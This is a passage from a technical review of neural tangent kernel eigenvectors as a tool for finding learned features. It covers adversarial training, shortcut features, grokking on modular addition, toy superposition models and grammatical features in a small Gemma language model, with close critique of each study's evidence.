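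In both ordinary and adversarial training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. With adversarial training it rotated farther but settled sooner, after a few epochs. Its norm, a measure of its overall size, also stopped growing early, whereas with ordinary training the norm kept rising and became orders of magnitude larger. Tsilivis and Kempe find this unsurprising, since a robust model should assign similarity between inputs more conservatively.

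They also measured how much of the kernel lay in its top 20 eigenvalues:

(λ₁² + … + λ₂₀²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

This share rose higher in adversarial training than in ordinary training, and stayed higher. The top 20 eigenvectors also rotated substantially, more than in ordinary training. Since leading features tend to be robust, Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that adversarial training both changes the robust features and makes the network depend on them more.

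The measurements support the first half of that conclusion more directly than the second. Squaring the eigenvalues exaggerates how dominant the leading ones are. If a kernel has 20 eigenvalues of 10 and 230 of 1, the top 20 account for 90% of the sum of squares but only 47% of the plain sum. A larger eigenvalue also means that a feature is learned faster, not that it contributes more to the fully fitted output. Tsilivis and Kempe showed that the leading features of fixed kernels tend to be robust, but they did not score the features of the adversarially trained kernels.

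At first sight, Loo and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In their networks, adversarial training gave the kernel a higher effective rank, which means that its eigenvalues were more evenly spread. The two findings can both be true, as a comparison of two small kernels shows:

| Eigenvalues | Share of top two, squared | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 1, 1 | 98.1% | 2.2 |
| 5, 5, 0.5, 0.5 | 99.0% | 2.7 |

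The top two eigenvalues make up a larger share of the total in the second kernel, but its effective rank is higher because those two eigenvalues are equal. Adversarial training could similarly increase the largest eigenvalues' share of the total while making them more equal.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) revisited both studies with a longer schedule. They trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150, which is standard for adversarial training. The kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs and then stayed almost still until epoch 100. It started changing again after the first cut and kept changing until training ended. A kernel that seems to have settled may therefore change again when the learning rate drops, and eigenvectors computed at epoch 90 may not describe the finished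 network.

Effective rank was also not a reliable sign of robustness on the longer schedule. Robust networks had a higher effective rank during the first 100 epochs, as Loo and colleagues had reported. By the end of training, effective rank was about the same for ordinary training and two kinds of adversarial training, and lower for TE, a variant of adversarial training that avoids overfitting to the training attacks.

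Li and colleagues disagree with Loo and colleagues about when the kernels diverge. Loo and colleagues found that adversarial training quickly leads to a different kernel from ordinary training. Li and colleagues report that all their training methods first led to the same kernel, and that the kernels became very different only after the learning rate fell. The disagreement may be one of degree. When Loo and colleagues switched a network from ordinary to adversarial training at epoch 50, the kernel changed much less than it had in the first few epochs, so the two kernels cannot have been very far apart.

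Li and colleagues tested their account by delaying adversarial training. A network trained with TE throughout had a robust accuracy of 55.2% on CIFAR-10. A network trained on ordinary images for the first 100 epochs and with TE afterwards reached 54.2%, and its training took 36% less time. Delaying TE until epoch 160 reduced robust accuracy to 49.6%. The network can therefore acquire most of its robustness late, if enough training remains.

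By the time the fragile network's kernel became robust, the network had already fitted its ordinary training images and had little error left to learn from. But switching to adversarial examples creates large new errors, which the later kernels can correct.

Freezing the kernel too early limits what adversarial training can achieve. Tsilivis and Kempe linearised their CIFAR-10 network at initialisation, after 25 epochs and after 50 epochs, and continued adversarial training each time. Progress stalled, though training did not collapse, and the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy was larger the earlier they froze the kernel. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) goes beyond fixed kernels and proves that, for two-layer networks on structured data, ordinary training converges to a non-robust solution and adversarial training leads to a robust one.

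More adversarial training does not always help. In Loo and colleagues' experiments, the adversarial kernel from epoch 10 supported a more robust classifier than the one from epoch 100 (62.1% against 55.5%). *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023) uses the NTK to study a related problem, in which wide networks lose robustness when adversarially trained for too long.

Adversarial training can also fail when it uses attacks that take little compute. Networks trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method sometimes lose their robustness suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. When Tsilivis and Kempe used this method on MNIST, the weight on the leading eigenvalues dropped below its level in ordinary training. Li and colleagues suspected that one-step attacks add an easily learned pattern to the training images that does not carry over to the test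 set. To imitate this, they trained with TE but gave all the images in a batch the same random alteration. Robustness collapsed in a similar way, and the kernel came to resemble that of the network trained with one-step attacks. Adding separate noise to each image prevented the collapse.

Li and colleagues drew their networks' initial weights from either a normal or a uniform distribution. The networks had similar accuracy throughout training, and their kernels changed at similar times, but the final kernels were different. Networks can therefore do a task similarly well with different kernel features, so a feature found in one network may not be necessary for the task. Comparing networks that differ only in their random seed would show how much of the difference between the kernels comes from the distribution.

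### Shortcut features

A feature can withstand small perturbations and still mislead a classifier. For example, small pixel changes cannot make a lake look like a forest, but a network that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them will fail on a duck standing in a field. Lim and colleagues studied whether such shortcuts correspond to the leading eigenvectors.

Their analysis of linear networks trained on clustered data also covers cluster means of any length. Suppose that cluster k makes up a share π_k of the data, that its mean has length m_k, and that the variance in every direction is σ². If the means are at right angles to each other, the direction of each mean is an eigenfunction of the kernel x · x′, with eigenvalue

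λ_k = σ² + π_k m_k²

A network trained with the squared loss gives that direction a weight of size

π_k m_k / (σ² + π_k m_k²)

In one example, the data form two clusters with opposite labels, each with a mean of length 2 and a variance of 1. The first cluster has the shortcut and contains 95% of the data.

| | Shortcut cluster | Other cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 1 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.8 | 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2 |
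| Weight | 1.9/4.8 ≈ 0.40 | 0.1/1.2 ≈ 0.08 |
| Weight if the variance were zero | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Points misclassified with variance 1 | 2.5% | 34% |

The misclassification rates assume that the points in each cluster follow a normal distribution. If the variance were zero, the eigenvalues would be 3.8 and 0.2, so the network would still learn the shortcut 19 times as fast, but the final weights would be equal.

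The unequal weights also suit the training data. Equal weights would misclassify 7.9% of the points in each cluster, compared with 4.1% of all points for the trained network. The network does worse only when the rare cluster becomes more common, and it would misclassify 18% of the test data if the two clusters were equally common there.

Lim and colleagues point out a limit of the theory. Ranking features by eigenvalue can give a different order from ranking them by weight, because lengthening a cluster's mean raises its eigenvalue but, beyond a certain length, lowers its weight. If influence is instead measured by the size of the output at the cluster's centre, it always grows with the eigenvalue, because the output there is the weight times m_k, and this product equals 1 − σ²/λ_k.

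Earlier work had instead blamed shortcuts on the tendency of classifiers trained with cross-entropy to maximise the margin, the distance between the training points and the boundary between classes. One remedy adds a penalty on the size of the output. Lim and colleagues proved that, as the penalty grows, the linear network's boundary approaches the one that the squared loss would give. That boundary still favours the shortcut, so controlling the margin is not enough to remove it.

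### Measuring shortcuts in real networks

To test these ideas beyond linear networks, Lim and colleagues used five image datasets in which an irrelevant feature, the shortcut, usually accompanies the correct label. They compared the true labels with a "shortcut label". For the photographs, they built this label from the network's mistakes by grouping the test images by true label and shortcut, and giving every image in a group the class that the network predicted for most of them. For the digits, they used the shortcut alone.

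| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Training images where both labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched-MNIST | Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | A patch in the corner | 95.0% |
| Colored-MNIST | Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | Colour of the digit | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land behind it | 98.7% |
| CelebA | Blonde hair or not | Gender | 99.1% |
| Dogs vs Cats | Dog or cat | Light or dark fur | 97.5% |

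They define two scores for a label. Predictability is the average product of the label and the true label, both coded as ±1. Availability is the uncentred alignment between the label and the empirical NTK. The last column of the table gives the values they report for predictability, but these appear to be rates of agreement with the true label. By their definition, a label that agrees with the true label on 95% of images has a predictability of 0.90, not 0.95.

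The Waterbirds experiment used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds. On the test set, where each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds, the network classified 93% of waterbirds on water as waterbirds, but only 47% of those on land. It also classified 24% of landbirds on water as waterbirds, compared with 0.6% of those on land. These differences are good evidence, independent of the kernel, that the network relies on the background.

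Lim and colleagues found that the shortcut label had higher availability than the true label for Waterbirds, CelebA and two digit datasets, Colored-MNIST and Patched-MNIST. They used a two-layer network for the digit datasets. Early in training, after 1,000 updates with cross-entropy, the average gap in availability over five runs was 0.098 for Colored-MNIST, but only 0.020 for CelebA, 0.016 for Patched-MNIST and 0.015 for Waterbirds. The reported spread between runs for Waterbirds was 0.045, three times the gap, but with the squared loss the gap was 0.018 and the spread was 0.008.

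The results for photographs are weaker evidence than they seem. Lim and colleagues derived the shortcut label from the network's predictions, which partly explains why it matches them. Even so, it matched them only slightly better than the true label did (about 83% against 82% for Waterbirds). They computed availability on 500 training images, and the two Waterbirds labels differ on only about six or seven of those.

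On these few images, the shortcut label also replaces "waterbird" with "landbird", which is already the label of about 78% of the images. This brings the list of labels closer to a constant pattern, which accounts for about 31% of the squared length of the true labels and 34% of that of the shortcut labels. If the kernel's leading eigenvector is nearly constant, as it often is without centring, this change alone could raise availability by up to 0.03, which is more than the reported gap. Centring the kernel would show whether any of the gap remains. The Colored-MNIST result does not have this problem, because its two classes are about equally common.

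Two other experiments are more convincing. When Lim and colleagues enlarged the patch in Patched-MNIST from one pixel to 7 × 7 pixels, the availability of the shortcut label rose. In Dogs vs Cats, they compared a ResNet-18 with random initial weights to one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats. Without pretraining, the shortcut label had the higher availability both early and late in training, and the network's predictions followed fur colour more. With pretraining, the true label had the higher availability, and the predictions followed it instead. The kernel and the network's behaviour changed together, although pretraining also changes much else about a network.

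Availability can also miss a shortcut. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds. Its test predictions matched the background more closely than the true label, but the background label had lower availability than the true label throughout training. The network had first learned to call every bird a landbird, because most were, and the true labels are closer to that constant answer than the background labels are. A network can therefore rely on a feature even if the feature has low alignment with the leading eigenvectors.

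## Small networks whose algorithm is known

For a few small networks, researchers have worked out the whole algorithm, including the intermediate quantities that the network computes. An experimenter can write each quantity as a list with one number per input and measure how closely the kernel's eigenvectors match it. Nobody has a complete list of the features that an image classifier uses, so researchers have to judge its eigenvectors by eye or compare them with labels. A match with an intermediate quantity is more informative than a match with the labels, because training tends to move the leading eigenvectors towards the labels anyway. Lin tested for such matches in two networks that add numbers and, in an earlier version of the paper, in one that compresses its input and reconstructs it.

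### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face with p hours. If p = 29, then 20 + 15 gives 6, the remainder after dividing 35 by 29. There are only p² pairs of numbers, or 841 in this case, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

Networks often learn this task by grokking, meaning that they fit every training example early, stay bad at new ones for a long time, and then improve steeply. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) credits Power and colleagues (2022) with first reporting it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. It soon fitted those pairs but began to get the others right only after about 10,000 epochs. They divide its training into three phases. The network memorises the training data,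 then gradually builds a mechanism that works for all pairs, and finally weight decay removes the memorised part. Test accuracy jumps only in the final phase, so the change looks sudden although the mechanism grew smoothly.

Their Transformer did not grok without regularisation, but Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found that a simpler network trained by plain gradient descent on the squared loss did.

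### Adding with waves

Gromov's network has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. Each number enters as a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a single 1, which marks the number's position, so the whole input has 2p entries. Gromov also derived a formula for weights that solve the task. Each hidden neuron has a frequency k and adds one wave for each number:

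h = cos(2πka/p + φ₁) + cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)

Squaring h multiplies the two waves. Because 2 cos u cos v = cos(u + v) + cos(u − v), the result contains waves in a + b, a − b, 2a and 2b. The output for a candidate answer q then multiplies the neuron's activation by cos(2πkq/p + φ₃). If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases cancel in one resulting term, which becomes ½ cos(2πk(a + b − q)/p). Every other term keeps a random phase, so these terms nearly cancel when the output sums over many neurons.

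The surviving cosines all peak where q is the correct answer. For p = 29 there are 14 distinct frequencies, and such cosines, one per frequency, add up to 14 at the correct answer and −½ at every other value of q.

Trained networks come close to this solution. Gromov found periodic weights after grokking, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ concentrated around zero. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a related theorem by Morwani and colleagues. Under this theorem, a network of this kind uses every frequency, with matched phases, if it has at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons and separates correct from wrong answers by the widest possible margin.

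### Two blocks of 56 eigenvectors

Lin trained the squaring network with p = 29 and 512 hidden neurons on 70% of the pairs. Its test accuracy rose from 0% to 100% between about epochs 75 and 100. Lin then computed the per-class kernels and averaged their eigenvalues over the 29 classes. There was one very large eigenvalue, followed by two blocks of 56 eigenvalues each, with a sharp drop at the end of each block. Networks with p = 19, 23 and 31 also had two blocks, with 36, 44 and 60 eigenvalues per block, respectively.

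The algorithm suggests what the blocks might contain. A wave with any phase is a weighted sum of a cosine and a sine at the same frequency, so the waves in a at all 14 frequencies can be built from a family of 28 functions. The waves in b, a + b and a − b give three more families of the same size, and a block of 56 is exactly the size of two families.

To compare a block with a family, Lin describes each by vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, takes the inner product of every vector from the block with every vector from the family, and adds up the squares:

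overlap = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

The overlap is 28 if the family lies entirely inside the block and 0 if the two are orthogonal. Rotating the eigenvectors within the block doesn't change the overlap. A random block of 56 directions would have an average overlap of 28 × 56/841, or about 1.86.

| Block | Waves in a | Waves in a + b | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27.54 | 0.13 | 1.83 |
| Second | 0.27 | 26.53 | 1.80 |

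The first block thus contains 98% of the family of waves in a, and the second contains 95% of the family in a + b. Lin also finds the waves in b in the first block and those in a − b in the second.

The evidence that this network uses waves comes from its weights, not from these scores. Because a has 29 possible values, a function of a with an average of zero has 28 degrees of freedom, and every such function is a weighted sum of the 28 waves. A function that picks out a = 7 therefore lies in the first block, once its average is subtracted, just as a cosine does. The scores show only that the first block consists of functions of a single number and the second of functions of the sum or the difference. They would be the same for a network that stored its numbers in a look-up table.

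### Why the first block exists before training

The first block matches the waves in a and b already at initialisation. The formula for the kernel explains why. For the output that represents answer q, it is

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ hⱼ(x)² hⱼ(x′)² + 4 (x · x′) Σⱼ wⱼ² hⱼ(x) hⱼ(x′)

where wⱼ is the weight from hidden neuron j to that output. The first sum comes from the output layer's gradients and the rest from the first layer's.

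The factor x · x′ is 2 for identical pairs, 1 for pairs that share only a or only b, and 0 otherwise. As a matrix over all 841 pairs, it has eigenvalue 58 for the constant pattern, 29 for each of the 56 independent functions of a alone or b alone, and 0 for everything else. The block of 56 therefore comes from the input encoding. Lin calls it "essentially symmetry-protected", because adding 1 modulo 29 to every a or every b leaves the dataset unchanged.

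The same block appears in the complete kernel of a very wide untrained network with normally distributed weights. The table below compares that kernel with the one Gromov's weights would give. It leaves out the constant pattern and gives each eigenvalue as a multiple of the smallest in its column. The last column assumes that the waves in both layers have the same height and that the random phases average out.

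| Patterns | Number | Untrained | Gromov's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves in a or b | 56 | 15.5 | 16.3 |
| Waves in a + b or a − b | 56 | 1 | 8.3 |
| All others | 728 | 1 | 1 |

Learning the algorithm hardly changes the relative size of the first block's eigenvalues. What it adds is the second block.

The first block's match with the waves is therefore not evidence of learning. Lin suggests that one could perhaps have used this match at initialisation to predict that the network would use Fourier features. But the untrained kernel would be the same if the labels were products or random numbers, and its first block does not favour waves over other functions of one number. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) similarly argues that the ability of Fourier features to represent modular addition doesn't mean training must discover them.

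The untrained kernel could not solve the task either. In the wide limit, its value for an unseen pair and a training pair depends only on whether they share a number. Kernel regression therefore scores a candidate answer only by how often it occurs in training with the same a or the same b. The correct answer never occurs with either, because one number and the answer determine the other number, so such a training pair would be the unseen pair. Regression would give the correct answer one of its lowest scores and do worse than random guessing, which would be right 3.4% of the time. This may partly explain why test accuracy starts at 0%.

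The first block also shows that a feature can be essential to a network's computation and still have no effect on the kernel regression prediction. For any answer q and any a, exactly one b gives that answer, so the labels for q are unrelated to a alone. On the full dataset, all 56 eigenvectors therefore have zero projection onto the labels and contribute nothing to the prediction. But the network must represent both numbers before it can add them.

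### The block that training adds

In the wide untrained kernel, the waves in a + b and a − b have the same eigenvalue as 728 other patterns. The 56 eigenvectors that follow the first block should therefore overlap with the waves in a + b by only about 2 out of 28. Lin found a small overlap at initialisation, which rose smoothly until about the end of grokking, fastest around its onset. Unlike the match in the first block, the increased overlap has to come from training.

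The paper's earlier version, from February 2026, emphasised the eigenvalues instead. The second cliff appeared when the network grokked, while the eigenvectors had started to align well before and continued afterwards, with no special change at that point. The two accounts are compatible, since alignment can increase smoothly and still be fastest at the onset of grokking. Both fit the finding by Nanda and colleagues that the general mechanism grows before test accuracy jumps. But the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection, because much else changes at the same moment. In Gromov's network, for example, the weights started growing at the onset of grokking.

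The overlap of 26.53 also has a simple explanation. Combinations of the waves in a + b can produce every function of the answer, including the labels for all 29 classes, so a high overlap with these waves means that the kernel has aligned with the labels, as trained kernels often do.

No label depends on a − b alone, and a network could add numbers without computing it. The second block contains waves in a − b because this particular algorithm squares the sum of two waves, which produces waves in both a + b and a − b. The output layer cancels the waves in a − b, so about half of the second block consists of features that the hidden layer computes but the answer barely depends on. One could test this by removing these waves from the hidden activations and checking whether accuracy stays the same.

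Finding this block may not require the kernel. With Gromov's weights, the block comes entirely from the output layer's part of the kernel, which is the Gram matrix of the hidden activations. Principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in those activations, should therefore find nearly the same waves without any gradients.

Individual eigenvectors in both blocks are mixtures of waves, and Lin used a smoothness rule to separate them. In the first block, Lin looked for the combinations of eigenvectors that change least when a increases by one. Half of them do not change at all, so they are functions of b alone. Lin sorted these by how much they change when b increases by one, which puts the slowest wave first. The resulting directions matched the waves one to one. In the second block, a similar rule based on changes along the diagonals a + b and a − b separated the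 waves approximately.

This success adds little to the overlap scores, because the smoothness rule produces waves from any block that contains every function of a and every function of b. Using the rule doesn't require knowing the weights, but it does require knowing that the numbers lie on a clock and, for the second block, that sums and differences matter.

In the February version, Lin also tried to identify the directions without comparing them with known features. Lin ran gradient ascent from a random input on the score for a wave in b with frequency k, and the resulting input had k peaks among the entries for b. Someone who did not know the algorithm might have recognised a wave from these peaks, although the smoothness rule had already separated the directions.

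### A Transformer with a few frequencies

A network that uses only some frequencies allows a more specific test, because a few waves cannot represent every function of a number. In the Transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied, the embedding, which turns each number into a list of activations, represents a and b by sines and cosines at a few key frequencies. The attention layer and the MLP, an ordinary layer of neurons, combine these into waves in a + b. The unembedding then turns the final activations into logits, comparing a + b with each candidate answer c through terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

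Interventions support this account. Nanda and colleagues identified five key frequencies in their main network, with p = 113. Removing these reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. The embedding also contained a sixth frequency that later layers did not seem to use much, so a frequency's presence in the embedding does not show that the network depends on it.

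*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found sparse frequencies after grokking in a Transformer and in two MLPs with activation functions other than squaring, for p = 97 and one random seed each. Repeating the kernel test on one of these MLPs would show whether the kernel's eigenvectors correspond specifically to the frequencies the network uses. The squaring network cannot show this because it uses every frequency.

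Lin trained a one-layer Transformer with p = 29, 64 activations per position and 256 MLP neurons on half of the pairs, using cross-entropy. In the main run, the key frequencies were k = 1 and k = 12. The full kernel is the sum of the layerwise kernels, which differed by orders of magnitude because the network has no normalisation layers to keep activations at a similar scale. The leading eigenvectors of the full kernel would have described mostly one layer, so Lin analysed each layerwise kernel separately.

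The table compares them with two families at the key frequencies. The first contains cos(2πka/p) + cos(2πkb/p) and the sine counterparts, and the second contains the waves in a + b. Each family has four members, so a perfect overlap is 4.

| Weights | Eigenvectors | Wave in a plus wave in b | Wave in a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (value and output) | 1–5 | 3.86 | 0.12 |
| MLP input | 1–5 | 3.89 | 0.05 |
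| MLP output | 1–5 | 3.90 | 0.02 |
| MLP output | 6–9 | 0.02 | 3.94 |
| Unembedding | 1–5 | 0.02 | 3.97 |
| Unembedding | 6–9 | 3.92 | 0.00 |

Random vectors had overlaps of 0.10 to 0.16. The expected overlap for random directions over all 841 pairs is lower, about 0.02 (5 × 4/841), but the difference is too small to matter here. Lin suggests that the leading group has five eigenvectors instead of four because a constant pattern mixes with the waves.

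Where waves in a + b appear in the network also fits the algorithm. They are nearly absent from the kernels for the attention weights and the MLP's input weights, but appear in the kernels for the weights that act after the MLP's neurons have combined the two numbers.

Part of this agreement follows directly from the formulas. The unembedding's kernel is the Gram matrix of the final activations, and the MLP output's kernel is the Gram matrix of the MLP's activations times a constant for each class. For these weights, the kernel analysis is therefore principal component analysis of the activations without first subtracting their average. Gradients affect the eigenvectors only in the kernels for the attention weights and the MLP's input weights.

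The main run was also unusually clear. In February, Lin described it as "a run with clear spectral separation" and reported that sharp cliffs did not appear consistently with other random seeds. The next four seeds, each trained for 4,000 epochs, gave weaker matches. The table sorts them by test accuracy and shows each overlap as a percentage of its maximum.

| Key frequencies | Test accuracy | MLP input, wave in a plus wave in b | Unembedding, wave in a + b |
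|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 92% | 80% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 77% | 71% |
| 4 | 67.0% | 68% | 55% |

Lin suggests that these runs had not finished training, and the table fits this, since both overlaps fall as accuracy falls. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how weight decay in two-layer networks gradually removes the frequencies that the solution does not need, which could cause such a pattern. The four runs suggest that the eigenvectors track how far the network has learned its own waves, but they are too few to establish the relationship.

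Without sharp cliffs, though, it is hard to know how many eigenvectors to examine. Lin examined one more than twice the number of key frequencies, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar network would not know how many key frequencies it has.

### Features in superposition

The February version also covered a network that stores features in superposition, which means that it represents more features than its hidden layer has neurons. The network comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. It compresses a list of n numbers into m hidden ones and then tries to reconstruct the list:

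f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each of the n numbers is a feature, so the experimenter knows the features by construction. A feature is zero with probability S, and the loss multiplies the squared error on feature i by Iⁱ, so later features matter less. Lin used n = 50 and I = 0.8, and varied m and S.

The eigenvalues of the flattened kernel dropped sharply in two places. One drop tracked the number of features the network could reconstruct, and the other came at 50, the total number of features. After a rescaling, the leading eigenvectors matched individual features, both when most features were zero and when most were nonzero.

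A simplified case shows why there can be one eigenvector per feature. Suppose each input has only one nonzero feature, and the ReLU zeroes every output except that feature's. If two inputs have the same active feature k, with values v and v′, the gradients with respect to W give a kernel value of 4|W_k|²vv′, where W_k is the column of W for that feature. If their active features differ, the kernel value is zero. Each stored feature then has exactly one eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, and that eigenvector has entries proportional to the feature's values across the inputs. This holds even if the columns of W overlap, as they must in superposition. The match depends on the network learning weights that zero the other outputs, unlike the first block for modular addition, where the match is built into the inputs.

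The rescaling is harder to justify. Lin multiplied the gradients of output i by I^(βi/2) before computing the kernel, because the standard NTK formula is for a loss that weights all errors equally. The value that matches the loss is β = 1, which turns the weighted loss into an ordinary squared loss on rescaled outputs. Lin tried several values and used β = 0.3 in the published comparison of eigenvectors with features.

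The choice of β greatly affects the eigenvalues. If the features are numbered from 0 to 49, β = 1 shrinks the last feature's kernel values by a factor of about 56,000 relative to the first feature's, while β = 0.3 shrinks them by a factor of about 27. With β = 1, the eigenvectors for the least important features could easily rank below those for unrelated patterns.

The theory does not specify β = 0.3. A researcher who chooses β by comparing the eigenvectors with the known features is using the answer that the method is supposed to find. Adjusting one number could not produce 50 matches by itself, but the rescaling also gives each output a different weight. This separates eigenvalues that might otherwise be nearly equal and stops their eigenvectors from mixing. It works because every output of the toy network is a separate feature. A language model's outputs are possible next words, so rescaling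 them would not separate its features in the same way.

The May 2026 version drops the superposition experiment and adds one on a small language model, for which nobody has a list of true features. The main claim also changed from February, when Lin concluded that the kernel "can surface learned features" in three toy benchmarks. The newer abstract, also on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, states that the leading eigenvectors align with "ground-truth or interpretable features". An interpretable feature is one that people can recognise, whether or not the network uses it, so the newer claim is weaker for the language model than for the networks that add numbers.

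## A language model, and the test of cause that is missing

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Lin compared kernel eigenvectors with grammatical categories. The model was Gemma-3-270M, a small model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 262,144. Some kernel eigenvectors tracked the grammar of the predicted word well, usually better than principal components of the activations. The experiment did not test whether the model's predictions depend on these eigenvectors.

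### Finding eigenvectors without storing the kernel

The direct way to compute the eigenvectors starts from J, the table of output gradients, which has a row for every combination of input and output and a column for every weight. Lin calculates that J would take 40,000 gigabytes of memory for 1,000 inputs, 100 million weights and 100 outputs. A language model has far more than 100 outputs.

Lanczos iteration finds the leading eigenvectors of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a list of numbers v, which can be done without storing the matrix. Since the kernel is JJᵀ, the product is J(Jᵀv). Jᵀv is the sum of the output gradients weighted by the entries of v, and ordinary backpropagation computes it in one pass. It has one number per weight, so it is a direction in weight space. Multiplying J by it gives the rate at which each output changes as the weights move in that direction,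 which software can compute in a forward pass that also tracks derivatives. Neither step stores J, and the program can process the inputs in small batches.

Repeated multiplication increases the relative weight of eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. The two-input ReLU kernel from earlier has eigenvalue 2/3 for (1, 1) and 1/3 for (1, −1). If v starts as (1, 0), an equal mix of the two, each multiplication doubles the weight of (1, 1) relative to (1, −1), so after five the ratio is 32 to 1. Lanczos iteration converges faster because it keeps the intermediate lists, makes them orthogonal and solves a small eigenvalue problem in the space they span. In this example, the first two lists span the whole plane, so it finds both eigenvectors exactly. Lin uses 50 multiplications to approximate the top 25 eigenvectors, which leaves out features with small eigenvalues.

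The vocabulary's size is a separate problem, because a flattened eigenvector for 1,024 texts would have about 268 million entries, one for each pair of text and vocabulary token. But the logits are a linear function of the model's final activations, z = Ur, where U is the unembedding matrix and r has only 640 entries. Changes to the earlier weights can therefore move the logits for one text in at most 640 independent directions.

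Lin therefore replaces the logits with (UᵀU)^(1/2) r, a list of 640 numbers with the same inner products. For example, if U turned a single number r into the logits (r, 2r, 2r), their length would be 3|r|, and the single number 3r could replace all three. The smaller kernel has the same positive eigenvalues as the full one, and multiplying its eigenvectors by U(UᵀU)^(−1/2) gives the corresponding eigenvectors of the full kernel. The smaller kernel's eigenvectors have 655,360 entries each, and the kernel would still fill about 1.7 terabytes, so Lin also needs Lanczos iteration. The reduction works for weights that come before U, but not for U itself.

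### Grammar in Gemma

Lin took 1,024 passages of 64 tokens each from TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, with 128 passages for each of eight parts of speech, such as nouns, verbs and punctuation. A passage qualified only if an automatic tagger assigned that part of speech to both the actual next word and the word the model predicted. Lin also kept six finer labels for the predicted word, such as past tense and plural, for a total of 14 properties.

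In each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of the layerwise kernel for one weight matrix, the MLP's output matrix. This matrix converts the MLP's hidden activations into what the MLP adds to the residual stream, the activations to which every layer adds its output. Each eigenvector has 640 entries for each of 1,024 passages, so Lin treated it as a table with one row per passage and used the table's largest singular component to give each passage a single score. That component usually made up most of the eigenvector.

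Lin used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the scores match a property. This is the chance that a randomly chosen passage with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. If two passages with the property score 5 and 3, and two without it score 4 and 1, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

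For each property, Lin used half of the passages to choose the best of the 450 eigenvectors and reported its AUROC on the other half. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA) of the residual stream, also with 25 directions in each layer. The table shows eight of the 14 results.

| Property of the predicted word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive verb | 0.9995 | 0.983 |
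| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner ("the", "my") | 0.758 | 0.717 |

The kernel did better than PCA on 13 of the 14 properties, all except third person. The average AUROC was 0.888 for the kernel and 0.854 for PCA. For nouns, the kernel ranked 0.6% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 3.6% for PCA.

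Chance doesn't explain these matches, because a direction unrelated to nouns would typically score within about 0.04 of 0.5 on the held-out half. The kernel's lead over PCA held up when Lin drew three new sets of passages, and over all four draws the kernel beat PCA in 49 of 55 comparisons. The lead is less certain for any one property, since the kernel lost on third person in two draws and its large lead on plurals became a small deficit in the last one. The 55 comparisons also overlap a lot, because they use one model and one collection of stories, and a past-tense verb counts under several labels.

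Lin computed the eigenvectors on all 1,024 passages, so the held-out half guards against choosing an eigenvector that scored well by chance but does not test how well the eigenvectors extend to new text. The scores could also understate what the kernel contains, because a property can be spread over several eigenvectors. Scores for principal components could be too low for the same reason.

Some of the matches may have a simpler explanation, which is that the eigenvectors track the last word the model received rather than a grammatical category that it computed. Of the 20 passages that scored highest on an eigenvector for infinitives, 15 end in "to", and the others end in "didn't", "didn't even" or "can". Of the top 20 for a noun eigenvector, 14 end in "the". In simple stories, the last word of a passage largely determines the grammar of the next word. A baseline that used only the last word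 would show how much of the matching it leaves unexplained.

### Is PCA a fair baseline?

Kernel analysis and PCA are closely related. For the unembedding matrix, as in the modular-addition Transformer, they differ only in that PCA first subtracts the average. For a matrix in an earlier layer, the kernel multiplies the similarity of the activations by a second factor. Considering one logit and only the last position in the text, it is

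K(x, x′) = [a(x) · a(x′)] × [g(x) · g(x′)]

where a lists the activations that enter the matrix, and g is the gradient of the logit with respect to what comes out of it. Two passages are similar only if their activations are similar and a change in the matrix's output would affect the logit in a similar way for both.

An invented example shows what the second factor can do. Suppose four passages come from stories about a dog or a kite, and the next word in each is a verb or a noun. Each passage has an inner product of 1 with itself, for both activations and gradients.

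| Two passages share | Activations | Gradients | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Type of next word only | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

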